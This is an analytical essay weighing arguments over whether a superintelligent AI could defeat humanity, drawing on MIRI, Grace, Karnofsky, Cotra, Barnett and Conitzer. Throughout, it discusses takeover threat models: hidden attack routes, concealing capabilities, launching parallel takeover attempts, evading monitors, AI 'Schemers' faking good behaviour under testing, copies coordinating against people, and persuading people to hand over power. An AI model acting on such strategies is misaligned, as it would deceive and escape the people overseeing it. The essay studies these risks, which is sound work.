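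Efficiency also doesn't guarantee winning, because an efficient agent may have no winning option. Arbital's definition compares the agent's strategy only with others that use the options the agent has, so proponents also need a reason to think that the stronger side has a way to win.

### Routes outside the list

A bank that fears burglars puts bars on the windows, a guard at the door and an alarm on the safe, but a burglar might come up through the sewer. That route can be called a *hidden option*, a workable course of action that the less capable side has not thought of and so has not guarded against. The bank has to think of every route because a single missed one is enough for the burglar to get in.

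If each of *n* unseen routes works with probability *p*, and the routes are independent, then the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, ten unseen routes give the burglar a 40% chance, and a hundred give him over 99%. Fourteen are enough to pass 50%. If the bank's staff had thought of every route, *n* would be zero and the burglar would have no chance, however clever he was.

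Two people who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether people have a decent chance if one believes there are ten unseen routes and the other believes there are a hundred. Nobody can count these routes directly, because anyone who could list one would already have seen it. Discoveries by AI systems give some indirect evidence about how much people tend to miss.

The result also changes a great deal if the routes are not independent. Suppose people have a safeguard that stops every route at once, and it works half the time. When it fails, each route has a 10% chance of working, so each still has a 5% chance overall. The last column of the table goes further and assumes that every route depends on the same chance event.

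| Unseen routes | Independent | One safeguard stops them all half the time | All depend on one lucky break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99% | 50% | 5% |

In the middle case, adding routes cannot raise the total above 50%. Dependence can also help the attacker. If exactly one of twenty keys opens a door, trying one key gives a 5% chance of getting in, trying ten gives a 50% chance, and trying all twenty is certain to work.

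Failed attempts may also expose the attacker. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people, who then shut the machine down, its total chance of success is about 10% whether it has ten routes or a million.

Proponents reply that the 5% describes how little the human observer knows about each route, and that a much better planner might know which one will work before trying any. It would then make a single attempt and succeed if any workable route existed, which brings the figure for ten routes back up to 40%. MIRI expects a superintelligence to keep its full capabilities secret, make itself indispensable or undetectable, and refuse to offer a fair fight. If it has to, it can prepare many takeover attempts and launch them at once, and only one needs to work.

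How far this answer applies depends on how much the machine can work out by reasoning alone. Some plans have a step that nobody can check without trying it, such as whether a particular laboratory will fill a strange order without calling the police. For those plans, the true figure is somewhere between 10% and 40%, even if all the other assumptions hold.

The people guarding against the machine can look for steps that every route requires, which is more useful than lengthening their list. A burglar who comes through the sewer still has to get the money out of the building. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests having cheap, fast language models continuously read an AI system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. It also notes that people could make each obstacle in the book's takeover story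 harder to overcome, for instance by tightening security at AI companies and biological laboratories. Someone who accepts relative efficiency will reply that the machine's plan will account for the monitors, including any weakness in them that a person could find. That is a fair reply, but the machine could know about an obstacle and still be unable to get past it.

### Cats, an heir, some aliens and an old army

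Several writers have tried to make options hidden from the weaker side easier to grasp by putting the reader on or near the stronger side. Kesteloot's *AGI Analogies* (2018), a blog post, starts with two cats that agree to stay where they are. A person with a laser pointer can break the agreement in seconds. One cat might have thought of tempting the other across the room, but no cat would have thought of inventing a laser, and the cats do not recognise the red dot as an attack. Kesteloot adds that cows get people to house, feed and protect them by tasting good, whereas a human who wanted a rich patron would have tried flattery or a good argument.

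Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, puts the reader on the weaker side by asking them to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire a grown-up to run the company and manage everything else, and can judge applicants only by an interview or a trial task. Some applicants are "Saints" who want to help, some are "Sycophants" who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are "Schemers" who want the company for themselves. A Schemer can behave exactly like a Saint during the trial, and the money may be gone by the time the child is old enough to notice.

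Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about a humanity with an average IQ of 140, in which one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, with one change in brightness each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, arranged as a grid. A second grid arrives ten years later. Physicists work out that the grids are pictures of a space with five dimensions and begin to infer its laws, and by the fifth grid they can predict nearly everything they see. Thousands of years later, the senders, who turn out not to be very bright, are still trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the aliens' computer. They pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix a few vials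 that came in the post, which produces tiny machines that give the humans power in the aliens' world. The time from first conversation to finish is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

The last comparison is military. MIRI says a superintelligence would win for the same reason a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. Kraus quotes a similar comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military."

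| Analogy | What it shows | What it assumes about aims | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and the laser pointer | The weaker side may not recognise an attack as an attack | The person wants the cats to move | The pointer uses a reflex people already knew cats had |
| The child heir | A poor judge cannot pick an honest helper by testing | Some applicants want the company for themselves | The child has no advisers and cannot look inside an applicant's head |
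| The alien message | Fast, able minds can learn a great deal from little data | The humans want to get out | The aliens take no precautions, and the speed gap is enormous |
| Soldiers and later weapons | A winning option can use facts the losers do not know | The two sides are already fighting | The modern army arrives with its weapons already made |

Only Cotra's story covers how the stronger side might come to have bad aims, and it is mainly an argument for premise 2. Kesteloot discusses aims separately, asking the reader to imagine a person without morals who can talk any jury out of a conviction.

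The laser pointer example is memorable because the person controls the cat so completely, but people's power over cats is patchy. An owner who can make a cat chase a red dot around the carpet may still spend twenty minutes failing to get it into a carrier. Kesteloot imagines that the human equivalent of the dot might be a long sequence of vowels that makes someone let an AI out. Perhaps something like it exists, but the cat example is no evidence that it does. The cow example is odder still. People bred cattle for their own purposes, so it shows that one species can end up working to spread another without any cleverness on the other's part. The cattle also fare badly under this arrangement, since people slaughter them.

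Cotra deliberately puts the child in an unusually bad position. A real heir would have a court-appointed guardian, and could ask one adult to check on another. AI developers can also run thousands of copies of a model through the same test, examine its internal workings and change how they train it, none of which an employer can do with an applicant. A critic could reply that these methods are no use if the developers cannot interpret what they find, which is roughly the child's problem again. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky uses Cotra's analogy to cover several challenges, including that AI might become vastly more capable than humans. He also compares that challenge to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, and adds that this "barely feels like an analogy".

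The moral Yudkowsky draws from his story *That Alien Message* is only that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as one possible theory by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one extra bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by probability), but twenty well-chosen bits can still pick out one possibility from about a million. However, the bits have to be relevant to the question. A film of a falling apple contains a lot of information about gravity and almost none about who has the keys to a particular laboratory. In the story, the humans get that kind of knowledge by talking to the aliens and reading their physics papers.

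The humans in the story also think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, since half a billion years pass for them in three days of the aliens' time. MIRI's own minimum picture of a superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, a speed advantage six million times smaller. The story may therefore convince readers mostly because of the speed difference.

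Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so MIRI credits its nation of scientists with roughly two hundred years of scientific progress every week. This is how a machine is supposed to get from today's weapons to the next century's. But MIRI adds that technology needs tests, which don't speed up as much as thinking does, much as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't let anyone do the shopping a hundred times faster. If a tenth of the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, then thinking 10,000 times faster finishes the project only about ten times faster.

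MIRI says a fast thinker would get round this by doing fewer tests. Google's programmers can try several designs a day, whereas the designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real test costs so much. A mind that fast would treat every project like a space probe, because every test would mean a long wait. It would also prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment can. If these methods cut the waiting from a tenth to a hundredth, the speed-up would rise to about 99, and two years of work would produce as much progress as there has been from the cavalry of 1825 to the present. Kraus doubts that it would be so easy. He accepts that careful simulation and faster laboratories could speed research up a lot, but thinks inventing something like microscopic self-copying factories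 might still be very hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

The military comparison also leaves out manufacturing. A modern army brings rifles, fuel and spare parts that thousands of factories made. A modern engineer alone in the 11th century without tools would know about rifles but wouldn't have any. A new superintelligence would be more like the engineer than the army, though it would start in a world full of factories that take orders by email.

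One part of the comparison still holds. *Strong uncontainability*, a LessWrong reference entry, imagines asking somebody from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder, or running a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, and if they saw the blueprint they would have no reason to think it would work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or what electricity can do. People would therefore fail to recognize some of a machine's options even if it showed them its plans. The entry also notes, on the other side, that people now understand some subjects thoroughly and can be confident, for example, that no mind of any size could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

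### Chess has rules

Chess is an unusual contest to generalize from. Both players see the whole board, the pieces move only as the rules allow, and luck plays almost no part. Skill may decide so much in chess because the rules exclude everything else that could decide a game. A critic can therefore accept that Stockfish beats everyone and deny that this is strong evidence about a struggle over power stations, where each side has secrets and accidents happen.

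Proponents reply that an open world makes things worse for the weaker side. In MIRI's view, people could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack by a superintelligence and still have covered only a small fraction of the possibilities. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this with a chess game between two people in a real room. Besides making legal chess moves, a player who wants to win can annoy, drug or shoot the opponent, offer to lose future games in return for this one, swap the pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

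*Rich domain*, a companion entry, calls a domain "rich" relative to human intelligence if it has too many possible strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to find all the best ones, and if people don't know enough about how it works to put firm limits on what can happen in it. On its scale from narrow to rich, noughts and crosses in the real world ranks above Go as a purely logical game, because a real opponent can be persuaded or bribed. The entry also mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which built a clock circuit by turning its transistors into a radio. Nobody would call that program intelligent, yet its solution fell outside the domain its designers had in mind. Arbital adds that every game and every computer is part of the real world, so a domain is closed only to the extent that something separates it from the rest of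 the world.

But an open world also gives the weaker side more options. A beginner who would lose a thousand games in a row to Carlsen can still bribe a referee or bring a gun. Most of the tricks on Arbital's list take no skill at chess, and several take no great intelligence, only money, a weapon, or a friend on the organising committee. Extra options favour the stronger mind when they are hard to think of, as with the radio, but they favour the side with more resources when the main difficulty is having the means to use them. At the start of any conflict with an AI, people would have those resources.

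People would also have an advantage that no chess player gets, because they build the machine and decide what to connect it to. Bostrom acknowledges this when he writes that "we get to make the first move". MIRI agrees that people could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network and nobody to talk to. But it adds that such a machine would be useless, and that companies build AI because they want it to change the world, so they are giving it the access it needs to do that.

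## The view that intelligence is only one source of power

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies where AI is heading, accepts that intelligence helps an agent gain power. But in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that proponents of the third premise of that case give too little weight to other sources of power, such as money, social standing, allies, a reputation for honesty and freedom from discrimination. An AI with full access to the internet would still start without savings, a passport or a vote, and nobody would owe it a favour. Grace knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence eventually makes up for a shortage of the others. She still considers the danger from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could find disaster overwhelmingly likely.

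### Money, allies, trust and legal standing

Grace imagines two people, Charlotte and David. If Charlotte has more control over the world today, she may well have a larger share tomorrow, because money and influence help people get more of both. Proponents of premise 3 need a different claim, that Charlotte will end up with more control because she is cleverer, even if David starts with more of everything else.

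Whether an AI that starts with little wealth can catch up with people depends on its rate of return and how much of the profit it keeps. Suppose an AI controls a thousandth as much wealth as people do, and people's wealth grows by 3% a year. If the AI earns 30% a year and keeps all of it, it catches up in about 30 years. If it earns only 5%, it needs about 360 years. If it earns 30% but its owners take nine-tenths of the profit, its wealth grows by only 3% a year and it never catches up.

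Grace thinks an AI's owners might well take all the gains from its work. Companies pay people to get them to work, but an AI would presumably do the work it was trained for without wages. Without legal rights, it would also be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. Employers would have reason to distrust it, since they cannot check what it wants. If an AI is only slightly better than a person with good software, employers may keep the person because of that distrust.

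AI tools narrow the capability gap between people and AI agents. Grace points out that an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. A misaligned AI would likewise face people with AI tools of their own.

A shortage of resources could make an AI less likely to attempt a takeover, as well as less likely to succeed. Grace, for example, would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would probably help, but the attempt would require so many resources that it is never worth considering. An AI that needed nearly as many resources for a takeover would also do better to pursue its aims in some other way.

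Grace's best-known example concerns the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Even with his help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. Grace says people often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do when they imagine that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could quickly make better weapons than a whole country can. She puts the error at a factor of about a hundred thousand. Individuals today owe most of their power to knowledge and tools that others have built up. An AI twice as smart as anyone alive could therefore only buy a larger share of the technology already for sale, and its technology would not be twice as good.

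She allows for an exception. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. A machine that can solve one has overtaken all of humanity by being slightly better than the best mathematician. A takeover would probably require both breakthroughs of this kind and large amounts of ordinary work. Finding a flaw in software that everyone uses might take a single brilliant idea, but building an army of robots takes factories and many hours of labour.

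Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. A large company can do things far beyond any individual's ability. It pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and it seeks power. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future and ruin it. They cause problems, but few people think they will wipe out humanity.

Proponents can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. Grace answers that they must then include this difference in their argument, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. They could say that an AI is dangerous when it is both very capable and able to manage without human cooperation. That is harder to establish, because today's data centres still need people to supply and repair them, as did the machines Samuel Butler wrote about in 1863.

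### Clever people and powerful people

If intelligence usually outweighed other advantages, we would expect the smartest people to have most of the money and power. Grace doubts that they do, and says that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world."

People with higher IQ scores tend to earn more. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that follows a large group of American baby boomers. Other things being equal, each extra IQ point went with between $234 and $616 more income a year, so somebody 30 points above average would earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more. But the paper found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. According to Scientific American, people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110.

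Sweden has unusually good evidence on people in top jobs, because for decades its armed forces tested nearly every man at about age 18. Each man took a written test of cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed him to judge qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which economists call noncognitive ability. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The table describes the median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets).

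| Measure | Share of the population below him |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

About one man in six was cleverer than the median head of a large company. The interview score carried nearly twice the weight of the cognitive test in predicting who would become a chief executive, and a centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. The heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits explained only about a tenth of that premium. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes another study, of 59,387 Swedish men, in which the link between ability and pay did not hold among the very highest and very lowest earners.

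*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. The average score rose at every step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Elected politicians also scored well above their own siblings, so their advantage did not come mainly from their families. But the mayors, who ran the towns, scored lower than doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists.

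These results show that ability helps people rise but is far from enough, partly because top jobs are scarce. More than 60,000 Swedish men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company, but there were fewer than 200 such posts, so something other than those traits must have determined who got them. The low figures for pay and office therefore partly reflect this scarcity, and would be much the same even if ability were very useful in those jobs.

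High intelligence may even cost a leader support. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that leaders win over people who are less intelligent than they are but close enough to follow their reasoning, and lose people who are more intelligent and can pick holes in it. Suppose people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation above them. If the leader is *z* standard deviations above the group's average, the balance of support is

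support(*z*) = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normally distributed group that scores below *z*. The first bracket is the share who can follow the leader, and the second is the share who can criticise. The balance is highest when *z* is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which puts the ideal leader some 18 IQ points above the group.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested this on 379 middle managers, whose subordinates, peers and bosses rated their leadership. The main analysis covered the 171 managers with IQ scores. The theory predicted that this group's ratings would peak at an IQ of about 124. The ratings rose until about 120 and were falling by 128. They measure what people thought of the managers, which may differ from how well the managers led. Antonakis and colleagues also mention research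 on American presidents in which the more brilliant ones performed better but won office by the narrowest margins.

A superintelligence probably would not have this trouble. Simonton assumed that leaders do not simplify their message, because doing so would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A chatbot talks to millions of people separately and can adapt each conversation to the person.

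Proponents also reply more generally to all these figures that people are nearly identical in ability. Someone who had only watched races between cars with top speeds of 100 to 102 miles an hour might conclude that speed hardly matters and the driver decides everything. Grace anticipates this reply and answers it with the example of chess. She says the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. By these rough figures, the range among human players is large compared with the gap between amateur play and random moves. Computers also took about four decades to go from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

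However, the range in chess partly reflects years of practice, so it does not measure how much people differ in general ability. Chess is also an awkward example for Grace, since a player 2,000 points ahead practically never loses. Nobody has measured whether people differ that much in worldly skill, but if they did, and the cleverest still didn't run the world, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

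Extending the trend line to a superintelligence also gives an absurdly low figure. At the top of Zagorsky's range, a mind with an IQ of 1,000 would earn about $550,000 a year more than the average person. The calculation fails because an IQ score only ranks people against one another. The human data are therefore useful for judging an AI slightly more capable than the best humans, but of little use for judging one that fits Bostrom's definition. Even if proponents are right about the statistics, they still have to explain how the AI would get money, allies and legal standing.

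### Work that does not speed up

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) objects that intelligence has many dimensions and doubts that any one machine could lead on all of them. He says that engineers always have to make trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. Two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, machines outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

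Kelly's comparison is less reassuring than it seems. Machines took over most heavy work even though each could do only a few tasks, as when combine harvesters replaced farm labourers. A group of specialised AI systems with a shared aim could in principle take over most mental work in the same way.

Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back, is harder to answer. He says nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper. Somebody has to do experiments, and living cells take days, months or years to give results. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations help to pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, so people have to check them against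 reality. MIRI answers that a fast thinker would run fewer and better experiments on smaller things, but this would only shorten the wait.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument about organisations in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They look for ways to shorten this delay, asking whether some testing could move to computers and whether regulators could work differently.

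They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the wider view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades, with people and organisations mostly staying in control and more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They did not claim to know what would come after that, and they considered superintelligence, as usually pictured, an incoherent idea.

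As with MIRI's fast thinker, the part of a job that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If coding is 40% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build and getting it approved, even instant coding would let a company release only about 67% more programs.

The argument from organisations applies best to AI that works through ordinary channels. Managers, customers and regulators can slow down a new product because its maker needs their consent. A hostile AI would not seek their consent, and it could skip steps such as clinical trials that exist to show a product is safe. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and parcels to arrive, so Kelly's point also applies to a conflict. Slow adoption could also help people. If hospitals, banks and armies take decades to rely on AI, it has fewer places from which to do harm in the meantime,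 and people have longer to notice that something is wrong.

### A population of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that an AI would be dangerous even if it were no more capable than a skilled remote worker, because there could be so many copies of it. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

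Von Neumann alone could not have done the work of the hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project, but the three hundred million competent AI workers in Karnofsky's estimate could staff it 3,000 times over. The estimate rests on assumptions about a future system, but even if it is a thousand times too high, there would be enough copies to staff the project three times. Grace accepts the general point. She thinks AI systems that add up to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

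But the copies count as one population only if they work together. Companies will set them to competing tasks, and one copy may write advertisements against another copy's client. Karnofsky explicitly assumes coordination, because he wants to know what would happen if AI systems combined against people. In that case, he says, it would not help that many different companies and governments had AI, since the outcome would depend on the total strength of the AIs relative to that of humans. Coordination would also undercut Grace's point about tools, because the AI that people relied on for defence might join the other side. Whether separately owned systems would combine in this way depends on their aims, so the question belongs to premise 2.

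Having many copies of an AI helps less against Kelly's objection. Copies with many laboratories could run more experiments at once, but a three-week cell culture would still take three weeks. More copies also wouldn't give the AI legal standing or people's trust. Karnofsky suggests that the copies might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or appear to work for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. Either plan might succeed, but anyone they recruited could go to the police.

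### Power that people hand over

People may also give AI the other sources of power it lacks. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly including giving it direct control of robots and weapons. Grace describes another possibility, in which AI systems convince people that the systems are an oppressed minority and are suffering, and people willingly give them power.

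The reply that people may hand power to AI voluntarily best answers Grace's objection about money, allies and legal standing. The law may prevent an AI from owning property today, but people can change that law. If people give an AI power, it does not have to be cleverer than they are or defeat anyone. A handover would therefore show that people can lose these other sources of power without a fight, but it would not show that intelligence outweighs them.

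Grace's point about trust makes a handover seem less likely as long as employers and voters remain suspicious. Years of good service would reduce their suspicion, whether the AI shared their aims or was only behaving well for the time being, like the Schemers among Cotra's job applicants.

People could also hand over power one task at a time, without deciding to. A city that lets AI drive its buses can go back to hiring drivers. But if AI has also run the depots, the timetables and the driving school for twenty years, the city may have nobody left who knows how to do those jobs.

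## The view that AI made by people is not like an alien or a rival species

Some critics argue that people make AI for their own purposes, so nobody should picture it as an intruder. They mainly dispute premise 2, that an AI's aims may conflict with people's. Without such a conflict, a city that has let AI run its buses for twenty years has no serious problem. Many of the usual comparisons assume a conflict, since chess players want each other to lose, invading armies come to conquer, and aliens in films rarely come to help.

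### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on unfalsifiable stories, set out this view in 2024. He complained that people who worry about AI pass off analogies as arguments, and collected ten examples. Stuart Russell had said that building superintelligent machines was sort of like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had compared predicting future AI to working out how octopuses will think when only their sea-snail ancestors exist. Others had compared AI to nuclear weapons or an engineered virus. Barnett argued that such comparisons leave listeners with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, even if the speaker meant them loosely and no credible model supports the picture.

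Barnett's main example came from Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra. She relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is small and still tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows how a carefully raised creature could turn on its keeper, but argued that it does not show this is likely. He suspected that people choose such animals for the image they evoke. He also thought the retriever was more like AI in one way, because people have bred dogs for good temper over many generations and developers likewise select AI for good behaviour. Researchers do not generally breed chimpanzees for good behaviour.

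Barnett objected to comparisons with evolution for the same reason. Proponents say that natural selection "trained" humans to leave as many descendants as possible, yet people invented contraception, so a trained AI may also end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Barnett asked why nobody compares AI training to the learning a person does within one lifetime instead. He quoted Quintin Pope, another critic of the evolution analogy, who points out that each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so modern and Stone Age people are more like two systems with different training than like one system in a new place. One reader replied that genes are the most fixed thing about people and come almost entirely from ancestors who lived in Stone Age surroundings.

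Barnett pictured AI systems as part of human society from the start. Developers train them on human writing, so they speak human languages and probably share many human concepts. Companies build them to do work people need, and customers prefer the ones they can trust. Engineers test them and choose which to keep. Barnett expected AI to improve in small steps, with more regulation as its effects grew. He still thought plenty could go wrong, but not in a way that resembled the arrival of aliens or of a rival species that evolved on its own. He also found it odd that readers on LessWrong objected more to comparisons with domestic animals than to comparisons with aliens, since people have experience with domestic animals and none with aliens.

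### When a comparison counts as evidence

Barnett distinguished three uses of an analogy. An analogy can explain an unfamiliar idea, as when a teacher compares an electric current to water in a pipe. It can give the listener a picture, as the lion cub analogy does. It can also present a past case as a member of a *reference class*, the set of past cases someone uses to predict what will happen in a new one.

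Neither a good explanation of an idea nor a vivid picture of it is evidence that the idea is true. Only a reference class can provide evidence, because it shows how often something has happened. Even then, Barnett said, the person using it has to look for all the relevant cases, including those that count against their conclusion.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose people have tried to keep 100 wild species in their homes, and the adults of 90 proved dangerous. Someone who counted all 100 would put the risk from the next species at about 90%. Someone who considered only chimpanzees would put it near 100%, and someone who had met only one species, a gentle one, would put it near zero.

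But suppose people have also bred ten species for good temper over many generations, and only one is dangerous. That class gives a risk of 10%. Both counts are complete, so the estimate for AI depends on whether it belongs with the wild animals or the bred ones. Barnett had almost exactly this argument with a reader, who told him that the golden retriever was the more hand-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and each one took a long time. Barnett answered that AI training is much more like selective breeding than like taking an animal from the wild. Counting more animals would not have settled the disagreement. Another reader called such exchanges "reference class tennis" and suggested that a class is good evidence only to the extent that nobody disputes it.

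### Doing without analogies

Several readers doubted that anyone could follow Barnett's advice to rely on detailed arguments instead. Nobody can examine an AI that does not exist yet, so people have to reason from something they know. Barnett called his own picture a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, but one reader objected that this was also a comparison, with less of the reasoning stated. It uses the chatbots of 2024 where Cotra used a chimpanzee. Calling the extrapolation straightforward does not explain why the trend should continue smoothly rather than speed up or change direction.

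Another reader noticed that Barnett wrote of AI as "born" into society, which makes people think of children. The same facts could sound alarming if the description began with incomprehensible minds whose goals nobody knows, then said that they were everywhere and had befriended hundreds of millions of people. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as an illustration. That is a fair defence, but it means the passage is not evidence against premise 2, just as the lion cub is not evidence for it.

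Comparing future AI to something familiar can also make people too confident. If they compare it to today's chatbots, they may assume that whatever keeps chatbots safe will keep working, whereas people who compare it to aliens at least admit they do not know what it will do. Barnett thought the word "alien" can mislead too, because it makes many people picture a ruthless invader from a film.

Defenders of analogy also say that critics should judge the specific point an analogy makes, not whether the two things are alike overall. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that fields lack a string's other properties. Cotra made a narrow point of this kind about people who think of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, but nobody produces a modern AI's behaviour this way. Barnett agreed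 that Google Maps is a poor comparison but said that well-informed optimists do not use it.

Other readers proposed comparing rival analogies. The useful comparison for premise 2 is where each creature or tool gets its aims.

| Comparison | Where the aims come from | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | A separate evolution, without human influence | Developers train it on human writing |
| Chimpanzee | Mostly wild ancestors | It has no wild ancestors, and training shapes nearly everything it does |
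| Golden retriever | Breeding for good temper | It may learn to recognise when people are testing its temper |
| Child | Human genes and upbringing | It has no human genes |
| Google Maps | Programmers' instructions | Nobody writes its aims out line by line |

None of the rows shows how reliably training produces the aims developers intend. Some defenders add that most people need something concrete before an argument can persuade them. That is a reason to use analogies, but it does not make them evidence.

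### Humans in the service of ants

Even a completely loyal AI might be hard to instruct if it understood far more than people do. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans in the AI's place, as servants of ants. He assumes that the humans obey, doing what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the servants.

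In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, and the ants understand both services. When a disease arrives, the colonies collapse because the humans stuck to their tasks and never studied disease. In the second, the humans have more freedom, but they also crave the satisfaction of killing an anteater near a colony. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ants to spear. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

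Stricter rules are meant to prevent such farms, but they also keep the humans from rescuing the ants. In the third memoir, the humans are allowed to study in their spare time, and they identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they go on doing the same chores. In the fourth, they are allowed only to pass on information. They tell the ants where food is, but they cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they are allowed to use their knowledge only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but are not allowed to make an antifungal drug, so many colonies still die.

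In the last two memoirs, the humans may do much more. In the sixth, they may do anything that leaves alone what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is. In the seventh, a council works out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a right answer, because ants that could understand the choice would have to be very different from real ants.

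Barnett's picture is a partial answer. An AI trained on human writing already has the concepts of infection, consent and regret, and it can discuss them with people. People, unlike ants, can also learn new concepts. For most of history nobody knew that microbes cause disease, and now children learn it at school. A helpful AI could often explain an unfamiliar option and let people decide. People would be in the ants' position only when no amount of teaching could make an option clear to them. Conitzer thinks such options may exist, and points out that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But physicists can calculate with it and build things that depend on it, so people can sometimes use an idea well without finding it intuitive.

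Conitzer also describes kinds of AI that the comparison to ants does not fit. An AI might be only somewhat better than the best experts, so people could follow its plans with enough effort. It might be far ahead in a few abilities, such as speed or engineering, which he finds more realistic. Or it might imitate people very well with little understanding. He considers the last two potentially catastrophic and thinks much research on AI's aims is really about systems like these.

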